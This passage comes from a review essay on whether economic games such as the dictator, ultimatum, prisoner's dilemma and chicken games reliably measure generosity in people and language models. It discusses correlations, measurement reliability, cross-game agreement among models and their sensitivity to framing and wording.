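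Suppose half of all people would help in some situation, and people are divided into a more generous and a less generous half by how they played. A correlation of 0.14 would mean that 57% of the more generous half help, compared with 43% of the less generous half. This is better than chance, but not by enough to rely on when judging an individual. The true average correlation could be lower if studies that found no correlation went unpublished.

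### Whether it matters, and which conduct should count

In a 2011 reply to Levitt and List, quoted by Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez, the economist Colin Camerer wrote that most experimental economists agree that realism and external validity "are not especially important". A good argument for something like this view is that a laboratory is as fair a place as any to test the theory that people in general maximise their own earnings. Wang and Navarro-Martinez accept that bare games are appropriate for testing theories that don't refer to context.

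Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez doubt that many experimenters would be content to learn only how people play games. Later evidence supports them. In *Searching for the external validity of social preference games*, Navarro-Martinez and Pirla (2025) reviewed 52 papers from leading economics journals that used these games without any field data. In 34 of them (65%), the researchers linked the games to settings outside the laboratory. In any case, Camerer's argument doesn't help someone who wants to forecast behaviour from a game score, which is usually why people are interested in a language model's score.

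A more useful defence is that critics have tested the games against the wrong behaviour, but nobody has settled which behaviour is the right one. Navarro-Martinez and Pirla point out that this lets researchers dismiss a failure by saying that the game was never meant to predict that behaviour, and justify a success with an analogy invented afterwards. They therefore asked 89 people on the mailing list of the Economic Science Association, an organisation of experimental economists, which real situations each game resembles. For the dictator game, 48% of the answers concerned charity. For the ultimatum game, the largest categories were negotiations (23%) and labour relations (11%). The survey did not cover the game of chicken.

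By this standard, Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez tested the dictator game fairly. Two of their five requests came from charities, and choices in the game predicted neither donation. They did not test the ultimatum game fairly, because none of the requests involved bargaining.

Wang and Navarro-Martinez then asked whether the dictator game would predict donations better if it looked more like a donation. They recruited 440 people for three experiments. In the main groups, people played one or two versions of the game, then returned a few days later for an unrelated session that paid €15. As they left across a university square, they met someone collecting for a charity. A few weeks later, they received an email about volunteering, and the experimenters recorded how far they clicked through. Control groups who had not played any version gave similar amounts in the square, so playing the game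 did not seem to affect donations there.

Each version of the game added one feature of the encounter in the square. The second and third versions' correlations with donations follow from the increases that Wang and Navarro-Martinez report.

| Version of the dictator game | Correlation with donation in the square | Correlation with interest in volunteering |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, with another student as recipient | 0.21 | 0.16 |
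| Charity as recipient | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| Charity, with earned money | 0.58 | −0.04 |
| Charity, with earned money and a collector at the door | 0.65 | 0.03 |

The large improvement came when people had to earn the money, plausibly because people give freely when an experimenter has just handed them the money, including many who would give nothing of their own. Those who gave nothing in the square had given the charity an average of €1.96 out of €5 in the second version. The experiments did not test earned money with a student as recipient, so the improvement may depend on both earning the money and having a charity as the recipient.

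A correlation of 0.65 is very high for two separate pieces of behaviour, but the last version keeps little of the original game. Participants leave a session with coins they have earned, and a woman with a bucket asks them to give to a charity. A few days later they leave another session with coins, and a different woman with a bucket asks the same thing. The result shows that people behave consistently when they face nearly the same situation twice. It is much weaker evidence that the game measures generosity in general, and the last column of the table suggests that it doesn't, since the added features did not improve the prediction of volunteering and may have made it slightly worse.

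The standard dictator game was still at least as good a guide to the two behaviours as the questionnaires psychologists ordinarily use. The game correlated with the behaviours at 0.21 and 0.16, while none of the same participants' questionnaire scores for empathy and the "Big Five" personality traits correlated with either behaviour at more than 0.15.

### Why a single act is a poor yardstick

Wang and Navarro-Martinez also found a correlation of only 0.02 between giving in the square and interest in volunteering among 366 people. If one charitable act barely predicts another, it is unreasonable to expect a ten-minute game to predict both.

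Any single act depends on much besides character. Someone may walk past a charity collector because they are late for a train, or give because a friend is watching. *Improving the measurement of prosociality through aggregation of game behavior* (Haesevoets, Reinders Folmer and Van Hiel, 2022) compares using a single game to grading a student with one multiple-choice question. It cites the Stanford-Binet intelligence test, in which single items correlate at only 0.15 with each other, subtests of four or five items at 0.30 to 0.40, and the two large batteries at around 0.80. The correlations rise because the accidents that affect each item tend to cancel out in larger sets, not because the items are better.

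Statisticians have a formula for what such accidents do to a correlation:

observed correlation = underlying correlation × √(reliability of the game × reliability of the field measure)

Suppose the underlying correlation between a person's play and their general helpfulness is 0.5, and the game's reliability is 0.75, the middle of the 0.7 to 0.8 range that Thielmann, Spadaro and Balliet report for repeated play. Suppose also that helpful acts correlate with each other at 0.1, a figure invented for this example. Any one act then has a reliability of 0.1 as a sign of general helpfulness. The observed correlation between play and a single act would be 0.5 × √(0.75 × 0.1), or about 0.14, which happens to match the average in the meta-analysis.

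Now suppose the researcher records 20 helpful acts by each person and adds them up. The reliability of a total of *k* acts that correlate at *r* with each other is *kr*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*), here 0.69. The observed correlation rises to 0.36, although neither the people nor the game has changed. This shows only that the correlation could be 0.14 even if the underlying link were substantial. A weak underlying link and a more reliable field measure could also produce a correlation of 0.14.

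The two behaviours in Wang and Navarro-Martinez's study are an extreme case, with a correlation of only 0.02. If they reflect a shared disposition equally and have nothing else in common, a perfect measure of that disposition would correlate with each of them at √0.02, or 0.14. With 366 people, the true correlation between the behaviours could be as high as about 0.12, which would raise the figure to 0.35, still a low correlation.

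Haesevoets and colleagues (2020) tested the effect of combining measurements. They had 178 Belgian psychology students play eight versions each of the prisoner's dilemma, a public goods game and a commons dilemma, in which players decide how much to take from a shared pool. The students also completed twelve measures of prosocial behaviour, including giving blood, donations, commuting and environmental habits. The table shows the average correlation for single measurements, for the eight versions of a game combined, and for both the versions and the behaviours combined.

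| Game | One version, one behaviour | Eight versions, one behaviour | Eight versions, all behaviours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.28 |
| Public goods game | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.28 |
| Commons dilemma | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.12 |

For the first two games, combining measurements roughly doubled the correlation, and much of the gain came from combining behaviours outside the laboratory. A researcher who repeats the game many times but compares the results with a single act outside the laboratory would therefore get only part of this gain.

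The students in this study reported their own past or intended behaviour, so those who like to think of themselves as helpful may have overstated it. In *Increasing the external validity of social preference games by reducing measurement error*, Wang and Navarro-Martinez (2023) had people reconstruct their days for two weeks, recording their prosocial acts, and play three games on seven occasions. Behaviour in the games correlated poorly with single acts, but much more strongly as the researchers combined more acts and more rounds of play. They concluded that the games do capture real dispositions. The daily records are still self-reports, but people are less likely to misremember yesterday than the past year.

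The dictator and ultimatum games may not benefit as much as the games in the table. The 2022 review by Haesevoets and colleagues leaves them out because players divide a fixed sum, so private gain does not conflict with a larger joint gain. In an earlier study that the review describes, the average correlation among five games that involve some form of this conflict was 0.31. Including the dictator and ultimatum games lowered the average to 0.22, which suggests that these two have less in common with the rest.

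Combining measurements also doesn't help when a game and a behaviour are barely related. The commons dilemma was highly consistent across its eight versions, with a reliability of 0.93, but it correlated at only 0.12 with the twelve behaviours combined.

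## What models do in the standard games, and whether the games agree

Economists first gave these games to language models hoping that models could stand in for human participants. In 2023 Horton presented models as simulated economic agents, or "homo silicus", and in 2024 Mei and colleagues gave chatbots a kind of Turing test to see whether their play could be told apart from human play. Many later researchers study the models' choices for their own sake. People's choices in different games are moderately correlated. This section covers what models do in each game, then whether their choices are correlated too.

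### Dictators and proposers

Many models split the money evenly in the dictator game. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) ran 100 trials of each of six games on four pairs of models. Each pair consisted of an ordinary model and a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers. GPT-4o, OpenAI's ordinary model, gave half in 99 of 100 trials. The four ordinary models gave between 41% and 50% on average, well above the human average of about 28%. In every pair, the reasoning model gave less, with averages between 28% and 42%.

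These averages don't show how much each model's answers varied. OpenAI's reasoning model, o1, gave 42% on average, slightly less than GPT-4o, but it gave nothing in 16 of 100 trials. The average and spread of its answers match what it would have produced by splitting the money evenly in the other 84. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, averaged 28%, almost exactly the human average, but its standard deviation was only 4 percentage points, far smaller than that of human answers.

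Li and Shirado see a parallel with a disputed finding that people who decide quickly cooperate more than those who deliberate. They also made GPT-4o deliberate before playing a public goods game. It paid into the shared fund in 96% of trials when it answered directly and in 33% when it first worked through 15 steps. But GPT-4o wrote the steps itself, and in one five-step example the last step included "ensure self-interest". Part of the drop may therefore come from the content of the steps rather than the extra reasoning.

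The effect of reasoning may also be limited to games with no future rounds. Affonso compared three pairs of reasoning and non-reasoning models in repeated games, where even a selfish player can have reason to cooperate. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 39.3% of the time with its thinking mode on and 39.8% with it off. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 26.5% of the time with thinking on and 28.5% with it off. DeepSeek-R1 cooperated slightly more than its non-reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-V3.

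A Russian study suggests that models also look more generous than people when the rules allow them to take money. A group led by Petr Parshakov at the Higher School of Economics in Perm gave ten American, Chinese and Russian models two versions of the dictator game. In the standard version, the least generous option is to give nothing. In the other, as in List's experiment, the dictator could also take from the other player. According to the news site Rambler, the models gave 41% to 68% more than people do in the standard game. If people give 28% to 30% of the money, the models gave roughly 40% to 50%. When taking was allowed, the models took 29% less often than people, and took less when they did. Parshakov prefers to describe this as behaviour that looks altruistic within the task.

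Unlike the dictator game, the ultimatum game lets the responder reject the offer, so a proposer who thinks ahead should offer at least as much as they would give as a dictator. *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games* (Polachek, Romano and Tonguc, 2026) tests whether ten models do this. It uses the instructions from a 2011 experiment by Andersen and colleagues, in which 916 people in north-east India played for sums between 20 and 20,000 rupees. The largest sum was worth about 1,600 hours of local wages. The 2026 study adds a stake of 200,000 rupees and, in half the conditions, tells the model that it already has 493 rupees. Each model gave 3,000 answers, 150 in each of 20 conditions.

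Only five of the ten models offered more as proposers than they gave as dictators: GPT-3.5 Turbo (except at the highest stake), GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1. The other five, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, gave more as dictators, when the other player could not reject the split.

Polachek and colleagues conclude that half the models fail to grasp the strategic side of the game. The result also makes it hard to read the two scores as expressions of a single preference. A player who most likes giving away 40% will give 40% as a dictator. As a proposer, they have no reason to offer 30%, because they like that division less and the responder is at least as likely to reject it. The same reasoning applies to greedy, fair-minded and altruistic players, provided that they prefer a deal to no deal and think a higher offer is no more likely to be refused. So five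 of the ten models did not behave like a player with a consistent preference about how to divide the money, even though the experimenters changed the wording as little as they could between the two games.

DeepSeek-R1 was the most consistent model, in that it came closest to the selfish player of economic theory. It gave almost nothing as a dictator, and its most common offer as a proposer was one rupee, though it often offered more. In its written reasoning, it worked out how little it could offer without being refused.

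Most models also responded to the amounts at stake differently from people. The Indian proposers offered a smaller share as the stakes rose. Only Gemini 1.5 Pro did so steadily, while the other nine models' offers went up and down or stayed fairly flat. Most models offered less when the prompt said they already had 493 rupees, which had made no significant difference to people's offers. Four models offered more than the human participants at every stake, and two offered less at every stake. The comparison for the other four depended on the stake, so a model that is more generous than people with 20 rupees may not be with 20,000.

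### Money left on the table

In the ultimatum game, some models offer more than half of the money, which no player in Fehr and Schmidt's model of fairness would do. In *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, Araujo and Uhlig (2026) had six models divide sums from $10 to $10,000, repeating each prompt 50 times. Average offers ranged from 7.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5 mini to 67.9% for Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from Meta. Mistral 7B offered 62.3%.

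These averages also hide large differences between prompts. The model either played for itself or advised a person who was playing, and the other player was either a person or another AI. Llama 3.3 70B, a larger Meta model, offered about 92% of a $10 pot when it played for itself against another AI, but only about 20% when it advised a person. Its overall average of 44% is close to the human average of 40% but not to either of these offers.

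Araujo and Uhlig conclude that all six models give up a large share of what they could have earned, and that they give up more when the responder is a person. A rough calculation shows how both high and low offers can have this effect. Human responders hardly ever reject an offer of 40%, so a proposer who offers them that much can expect to keep nearly 60%. A proposer who offers 67.9% keeps only 32.1%, little more than half as much. A proposer who offers 7.5% does worse still, because people almost always reject offers below 10%. Both offers are poor choices for a player who wants money and knows how people respond.

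Araujo and Uhlig call offering two-thirds an "altruistic mode" and suggest that training models to be helpful and polite may have gone too far. The National Bureau of Economic Research version of their paper instead attributes the seemingly altruistic offers to the risk that the responder will refuse. If so, the high offers come from badly overestimating what it takes to secure a deal, rather than from generosity. They call this reasoning puzzling to a human observer. A model's stated reason may not be what produced its offer, but the explanation is easy to test. A model that offers 68% to avoid refusal should give much less in the dictator game, where nobody can refuse.

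### Yielding in chicken

Chicken is the game in which a high rate of yielding is easiest to mistake for kindness. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on it, including Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 mini. In this version, if both players yield, each gets 0 points. If only one yields, that player loses 1 point and the other gains 1. If neither yields, each loses 10. The researchers told the models to maximise their own points and asked how likely they were to choose each option. Most of the models gave a 90% probability of yielding.

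The models were instructed to play selfishly, and yielding 90% of the time is the equilibrium for two entirely selfish players, even though it sounds accommodating. If the other player yields at that rate, yielding brings an average of 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × (−1) = −0.1 points. Going straight brings 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−10), which is also −0.1, so a selfish player gains nothing by changing course.

Concern for the other player would raise the figure above 90%. An altruist would always yield. So would a player who wanted the largest joint total, unless they were certain that the other would yield, because the total is −20 in a crash and 0 otherwise. A perfect altruist would therefore yield only ten percentage points more often than a selfish player in equilibrium. Without accounting for this, comparing the models' 90% with the 76% that Kuper-Smith and Korn found in most versions of their game could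 wrongly suggest that models are kinder than people.

Varying the penalty for a crash would make the game more informative, because the selfish yielding rate depends on it. If the penalty were 2 points instead of 10, selfish players in equilibrium would yield only half the time, while an altruist would still always yield. A model whose yielding rate fell from 90% to 50% would be following the selfish calculation. If a model still yielded 90% of the time, the explanation could be kindness, caution or habit.

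Kundu and colleagues ran a variation that partly separates the motives. They were mainly interested in similarity, so they told the models that the other player's decision-making was a certain percentage similar to their own. At 0%, Gemma 4 31B, a Google model, stopped yielding altogether, and Gemini 3 Flash yielded only 70% of the time. The rationale was that a player who is completely different from its opponent can go straight without risking that the opponent does the same. But if the opponent always does the opposite, going straight leaves the opponent with −1 instead of 1, so a player who had been yielding for the opponent's sake would have had no reason to stop.

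The prisoner's dilemma gave a similar result. When the prompt didn't mention similarity, eight of the nine models that played it defected essentially every time. When it said the other player was highly similar, six of the nine cooperated every time, usually once the stated similarity reached somewhere between 60% and 80%. Each player got 2 points if both cooperated and 1 if both defected, while a lone cooperator got nothing. Some models treated a similarity of, for example, 70% as a 70% chance that the other player would copy their choice, and assumed that the other player would otherwise defect. On those assumptions, the expected score is 0.7 × 2 = 1.4 points for cooperating and 1 for defecting.

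Kundu and colleagues used another model to classify the reasons the models gave in their written reasoning. Maximising their own payoff was important to the models' reasoning throughout, while maximising the joint total was mostly absent. Written reasoning is imperfect evidence of how a model reached its choice, but here it is consistent with the pattern of choices. Several models' cooperation rates rose from 0% to 100% with no sign that the models had come to care more about the other player.

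These models were told to maximise their own points, and a person given that instruction might play the same way and still be kind in everyday life. The experiment therefore cannot show that the models lack concern for others. Nor does the yielding rate measure that concern, because a selfish player would yield equally often.

### The same model in another laboratory

Within a single experiment, models often give nearly the same answer each time a prompt is repeated. Araujo and Uhlig planned to run each prompt 100 times but ran only 50 because the answers varied so little. Similarly, GPT-4o chose an even split in 99 of 100 trials. If reliability meant only giving the same answer to the same prompt, many models would be far more reliable than people, whose choices correlate at about 0.7 to 0.8 when they repeat a game.

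This repeatability does not hold across laboratories. DeepSeek-R1 reliably gave about 28% in Li and Shirado's dictator game and, just as reliably, almost nothing in the one Polachek and colleagues ran. The stakes and currency differed, and the model version may have too. The wording also differed, and Andersen and colleagues had chosen theirs to draw low offers from human proposers. Either laboratory alone could have reported a precise and repeatable measure of the model's generosity.

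GPT-4o's behaviour in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma also varies between studies. It cooperated in 95 of 100 trials for Li and Shirado, but Kundu and colleagues found that it wavered between cooperating and defecting. Kundu and colleagues had told it to maximise its points and to reason before answering, which probably accounts for much of the difference. The 95% rate describes GPT-4o under one set of instructions, and someone who wants to know how the model will treat a customer has no particular reason to prefer that set to the other.

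The number of rounds also matters. Affonso's cooperation rates, which run from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6, all come from repeated games, most of them ten rounds long. The games include a commons dilemma and versions of the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game. The models knew the number of rounds from the start, so the last round has the same incentives as a one-shot game, except that players can react to earlier rounds. In the first round, players have nothing to react to, but cooperation may still lead to higher payoffs later.

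| Model | Cooperation in round 1 | Cooperation in round 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 57% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 32% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | 2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 13% | 1% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2% | 1% |

Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 54% of the time in round 9 and never in round 10, so its average of 56% over the whole game would poorly predict how it treats a stranger it will not meet again. Claude Opus 4.6 is the better candidate for a model that cooperates without an incentive. Affonso suggests that Claude may value cooperation for its own sake, but acknowledges that it may just not reason backwards from the last round. People in such games cooperate in the final round about 10% to 20% of the time.

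The averages also depend on the opponents. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in 93% of rounds after its opponent had cooperated and in 5% after its opponent had defected, so its average will be high against cooperators and low against defectors. Affonso had the nine strongest models play only against fixed strategies, such as always cooperating or copying the other player's last move, with one trial in each condition. The other 16, mostly cheaper models, also played one another. The often-quoted 48-fold gap between Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5 Nano is therefore between models that faced different opponents.

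Cooperation rates still varied widely among the 16 models that faced the same range of opponents, from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 57% for Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-5 Nano cooperated only 2% of the time even after the other player had just cooperated, so its opponents' behavior doesn't explain its low rate.

Scores also change from one generation of models to the next. Cooperation fell from 50% to 39% to 6% over three generations of OpenAI's Mini models, while in Google's Flash models it rose from 8% in Gemini 2.0 to 57% in Gemini 3. It can also change a lot between minor versions. It fell from 56% in Gemini 3 Pro to 36% in Gemini 3.1 Pro and rose from 23% in GPT-5.3 to 48% in GPT-5.4, though each of these four figures is based on fewer than a hundred games. Affonso found that a model's developer explained more of the variation in cooperation than its size, reasoning ability or generation did. Even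 so, a buyer could not have predicted from the developer alone whether the next version would cooperate more or less.

If training really changed how the models treat others, a good test should detect it, so these swings are not in themselves a flaw in the games. But a model that had only learned to recognise the prisoner's dilemma and recite the textbook answer would produce the same kind of swing.

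### Do the games rank models in the same order?

If the games measure one underlying disposition, a model that scores high in one should tend to score high in the others. Li and Shirado tested the same eight models in every game, so their results can be compared directly. The table shows the average share each model gave as a dictator and how often it cooperated in two other one-shot games.

| Model | Dictator game | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods game |
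|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50% | 95% | 96% |
| o1 | 42% | 16% | 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 47% | 96% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 30% | 3% | 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 49% | 3% | 23% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 28% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41% | 100% | 99% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended thinking | 32% | 96% | 93% |

Across the eight models, results in the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game correlate at 0.99. Dictator giving correlates much less with them, at about 0.35 with the prisoner's dilemma and 0.46 with the public goods game.

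DeepSeek-V3 is the clearest exception. It was one of the most generous of the eight models in the dictator game, giving almost half its money to a stranger who could do nothing in return, but it cooperated in only 3 of 100 prisoner's dilemmas. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking shows the opposite pattern. It gave less than o1 in the dictator game but cooperated six times as often in the prisoner's dilemma.

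Correlations of 0.35 and 0.46 are close to the correlation of about 0.4 that psychologists find between people's choices in different games. The theory of interdependence also predicts imperfect agreement, because a dictator has complete power over the outcome and a player in a prisoner's dilemma does not. It is therefore reasonable to argue that models meet the human standard, but eight models are too few to establish this. The models come in pairs from four developers, so they are not independent, and even if they were, a correlation of 0.35 would be compatible with a true value from about −0.5 to 0.85.

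The 0.99 is also less impressive than it looks because a public goods game is in effect a prisoner's dilemma with several players. In both games, defecting always earns the individual more. A model that acts on this argument will defect in both, and one that does not may cooperate in both. The agreement therefore shows that models treat two versions of the same problem alike.

The eight models also split sharply in the prisoner's dilemma, each cooperating either at most 16% or at least 95% of the time. People cooperate in about 37% of one-shot games, according to a meta-analysis that Affonso cites. Affonso also cites work finding that suitably calibrated models can reproduce average human cooperation across the classic games. But matching the human average does not show that a model's choices in different games come from one disposition.

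Results agree less well across the games in which players pay to punish unfairness. Li and Shirado let each model punish a player who had failed to cooperate with either the model itself or someone else. GPT-4o punished in 98 of 100 trials when someone else was the victim and in 13 when it was the victim itself. Gemini 2.0 Flash punished every time in both games. If both games measure willingness to uphold fairness at one's own expense, GPT-4o is about as strict as Gemini by the first measure and far more lenient by the second.

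Affonso's study is broader, covering 25 models and 38 games, but it also uses repeated play. GPT-5 Nano came last both for cooperation and for trust, which Affonso measured in games where one player sends money and hopes to get some back. LLaMA 3.3 70B, by contrast, cooperated only 20% of the time but had a trust score of 0.59, higher than the average for Anthropic's models, the most cooperative group. It also cooperated more often after its opponent defected than after its opponent cooperated, which no familiar motive explains.

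It is harder to tell whether cooperative models also bargain less aggressively. Affonso reports that they demand no less than other models when two players each claim a share of a pot, and concludes that cooperativeness and toughness in bargaining are separate traits. The evidence is that demands fell between 32% and 51% whatever the cooperation rate, but the paper gives no correlation. These demands come from games among the 16 mostly cheaper models, none of which cooperated more than 57% of the time, so they are weak evidence about the most cooperative models. The paper also reports that Anthropic's models demanded 32% to 41% and that OpenAI's newest models demanded more and offered less. This is roughly what one would expect if the two traits were linked, so the question is still open.

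Results from chicken differ most from those of the other games. In Affonso's data, 20 of the 25 models had a risk-taking score below 0.09, meaning they went straight in fewer than 9% of rounds. Yet 15 of the 25 cooperated less than 40% of the time in the dilemma games. At least ten models must therefore be in both groups, and an experimenter would label them highly cooperative based on chicken but rather uncooperative based on the dilemmas. Affonso classifies chicken under risk, not cooperation, and attributes the low scores to training that discourages extreme outputs. Self-interest would also explain the results, because it favours defecting in a prisoner's dilemma and yielding in chicken when the other player seems likely to go straight.

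The five models that Kundu and colleagues tested fit this explanation. When told to maximise their points, they defected essentially every time in the prisoner's dilemma and typically yielded 90% of the time in chicken. They also cooperated at high rates in the stag hunt, where cooperating is the best reply to a player who cooperates. Averaging the three cooperation rates into a single score would give a middling number for a player who had pursued its own interest in every game.

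The evidence for convergent validity is therefore mixed. Games with the same incentives give similar results, but the dictator game agrees with them loosely at best, and chicken can give opposite results. These findings give little support to a single score for a model's prosociality, but some to a narrower measure, such as its readiness to cooperate when defecting has the higher payoff. Even that support comes from games that appear throughout the models' training text with their usual names and solutions. Two such games could agree because a model has a disposition to cooperate or because it has learned how people write about both. To distinguish these explanations, researchers have to keep the payoffs fixed and change the wording.

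## Same payoffs, different words: experiments on framing, roles and scoring

Experimenters can present the same payoffs as a story about two drivers on a collision course or two companies in a price war. If a model's choice reflects how much it values its own payoff and the other player's, the story should make little difference.

### A score for sensitivity to wording

A payoff-equivalent framing is a retelling of a game that changes the words but not the choices or payoffs. The options may have new names, as long as every combination of choices still pays what it did before. Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues (2026), in *Same Game, Different Story*, build a robustness score on this definition:

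robustness = 1 − largest divergence between any two framings

The divergence is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a standard measure, scaled to run from 0 to 1. It is 0 if the model picks each option at the same rate in both stories, and 1 if it always picks one option in the first story and the other option in the second.

For example, GPT-4 once played chicken in two stories. It yielded 0% of the time in a business meeting and 99% of the time in a conversation between friends. The calculation starts by averaging the two into a blend, in which it yields 49.5% of the time and goes straight 50.5% of the time. It then measures how far each story is from the blend:

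- business: 1 × log₂(1 / 0.505) = 0.986
- friends: 0.99 × log₂(0.99 / 0.495) + 0.01 × log₂(0.01 / 0.505) = 0.933

The average of the two distances is 0.96, so GPT-4's robustness is 0.04, close to the minimum.

These figures come from an old experiment, which Nunzio Lorè and Babak Heydari published in 2024 with GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and LLaMa-2 as players. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues read the cooperation rates off the published charts rather than running new models, and kept two of the original five stories. Each rate is based on 300 answers from one model to one game in one story. The robustness scores below are calculated from those rates.

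| Model | Yields in chicken: business | Yields in chicken: friends | Robustness in chicken | Cooperates in prisoner's dilemma: business | Cooperates in prisoner's dilemma: friends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 13% | 34% | 0.95 | 9% | 32% |
| GPT-4 | 0% | 99% | 0.04 | 0% | 99% |
| LLaMa-2 | 14% | 93% | 0.48 | 3% | 91% |

Across the three models and four games, cooperation was 44 percentage points higher between friends. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues report 31 points because they shrink every effect by 30% to test whether their conclusion still holds.

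A high score can hide a change in behavior that would matter to a user. GPT-3.5 gets 0.95 even though it yielded more than twice as often between friends. A model can also score well by ignoring the game. One of the four games was the "prisoner's delight", in which cooperating pays more whatever the other player does. GPT-3.5 cooperated only 19% of the time in the business version and 43% between friends, so it usually chose the worse option in both. Because the formula uses the largest divergence, adding stories can lower a model's score but never raise it, which makes scores from different sets of stories hard to compare.

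GPT-4 may still have had a settled preference in chicken, because the story could have changed only what it expected the other player to do. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues list the same payoffs as the theory section's example, where a selfish player yields only if the other player's chance of yielding is below one in six. Friends presumably yield more often than rival executives, so a selfish player would have yielded less to a friend. But a player who wants the smallest gap between the two payoffs tries to match the other's move. That player would go straight against a rival and yield to a friend without any change in what it wanted.

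Another, simpler explanation is that the friends in the story were "aiming for compromise", which comes close to telling the model what to do.

### Adding numbers and removing the story

Newer models show a similar but smaller sensitivity. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.1 to turn entries from a catalogue of AI risks into 1,535 scenarios, each structured as one of six simple games. In one scenario, a defence minister must decide whether to limit autonomous weapons while a rival state makes the same decision. Overall, fifteen models chose the best option for the two sides combined 61% of the time, compared with 47% in the prisoner's dilemma and 77% in chicken.

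The scenarios describe the outcomes in words. When the researchers added the payoffs as numbers to the same prisoner's dilemma and chicken scenarios, choices that maximised the joint total fell by 10.6 points on average, and choices that fitted a self-interested equilibrium rose by 7.7. Choices that maximised the joint total fell by 15 to 30 points for the GPT-5 models, Gemini 3 Flash and two small open models. They hardly changed for Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Pro or Llama 3.3 70B, and rose for Grok 4.1 Fast.

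The models' behavior changed more when Cobben and colleagues removed the stories and showed only the payoffs of the 490 prisoner's dilemmas. The models defected about 91% of the time without the stories, compared with a little over half the time with them.

These two comparisons test different things. An arms race threatens people who are not players, and a table of payoffs leaves them out. A model that cooperates in the story and defects in the table might be responding to their absence, in which case the two versions are not really the same game. Adding numbers to a story keeps everyone in it, so the 10.6-point fall is better evidence that models choose differently when a problem looks like game theory. Even there, the model may learn something new from the numbers, such as how much worse a crash is than giving way.

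The researchers also told models what the other player was likely to do. In some versions of chicken, tested on six models, the players first exchanged messages or signed a contract. Models that expected the other side to swerve often went straight, whereas a player who wanted to match the other's move would have swerved too. Mutual crashes rose from 6% to 26% with messages and to 38% with contracts. For these models, at least, much of the yielding in chicken seems to have been caution, which they dropped once a crash seemed unlikely.

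### Who the other player is

Stories can also change the relationship between the players. In *Framing the Game*, Robinson and Burden (2025) had Llama 3.3 70B write short stories with the structure of a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. They varied the topic, whether the world was real or imaginary, and whether the players were allies, enemies or neutral. They then told three models to consider only the situation described and ignore future consequences.

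GPT-4o cooperated 72% of the time with allies, 61% with neutral players and 44% with enemies. Llama 3.3 70B showed the same order, at 54%, 49% and 40%. Most people would probably also cooperate more with an ally.

Other differences are harder to defend. GPT-4o cooperated in 67% of stories labelled "business", 53% of those labelled "international business" and 43% of those labelled "US business". In stories about allies in fifth-century politics, it cooperated 98% of the time when the story was set in the real world and 37% when it was set in an imaginary one. The stories do not state the payoffs, and Llama wrote a new set of stories for each combination, so differences in stakes between sets may explain some of these gaps.

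Robinson and Burden also showed each story twice, swapping the A and B labels on the options. The swap changed 15% of the answers from Llama and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 21% of those from GPT-4o. In most settings the models cooperated less when cooperation was option B, and in five settings GPT-4o's cooperation rate fell by more than 30 percentage points. Some answers would have changed by chance, but chance would not favour either label.

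A prompt can also tell a model that it is playing against a copy of itself, or a near-copy. This changes the player's incentives as well as the wording, because even a selfish player has a reason to cooperate with a copy that will make the same choice. The switch to cooperation in the previous section's similarity study is therefore evidence of how models reason about copies rather than of loyalty to their own kind.

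Results from games that mention a later meeting are similarly ambiguous. *Can Machines Think Like Humans?* (Ma, 2024) ran dictator games in which the recipient was a stranger, a friend or a stranger whom the dictator would meet afterwards. Eight of the ten main models gave more to the stranger they would meet than to the one they would not. The stated payoffs were identical, but someone who expects to meet the recipient has a selfish reason to be generous.

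### Neutral rewordings and system prompts

These explanations don't apply when the wording carries no information about the other player. In *Benevolent Dictators?*, Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025) wrote ten neutral versions of the dictator game and gave each to eight models ten times. Most models typically split the money evenly. DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3 Haiku almost always did so, regardless of the wording, amount or currency.

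Gemini 2.0 Flash was much less steady, and small changes in wording considerably changed how much it gave. It gave far more when the money was called "BTC" than when it was called "Bitcoin", two names for the same currency, and no social norm explains that difference.

The researchers also varied the system prompt. Short prompts such as "You are a helpful assistant" mostly made little difference, but longer ones taken from commercial chatbots sometimes had a large effect. The DeepSeek and Grok prompts made Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4.1 mini markedly more generous, while Claude's had little effect on any model. Companies usually deploy models with long system prompts, so results from a bare test prompt may not generalise to deployed models.

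Behaving consistently within one game is not enough to show that a model has a general prosocial disposition. DeepSeek-V3 split the money evenly under almost every wording that Einwiller and colleagues tried, but it almost always defected in Li and Shirado's prisoner's dilemma. Its even splits could come from a robust habit that applies only to one kind of problem.

The format of the answer matters too. In *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025) gave four models several games, including the dictator, ultimatum and public goods games. Asking the models to pick from a list instead of writing their own number significantly changed the answers of all four in about half the games.

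### Assigned personalities

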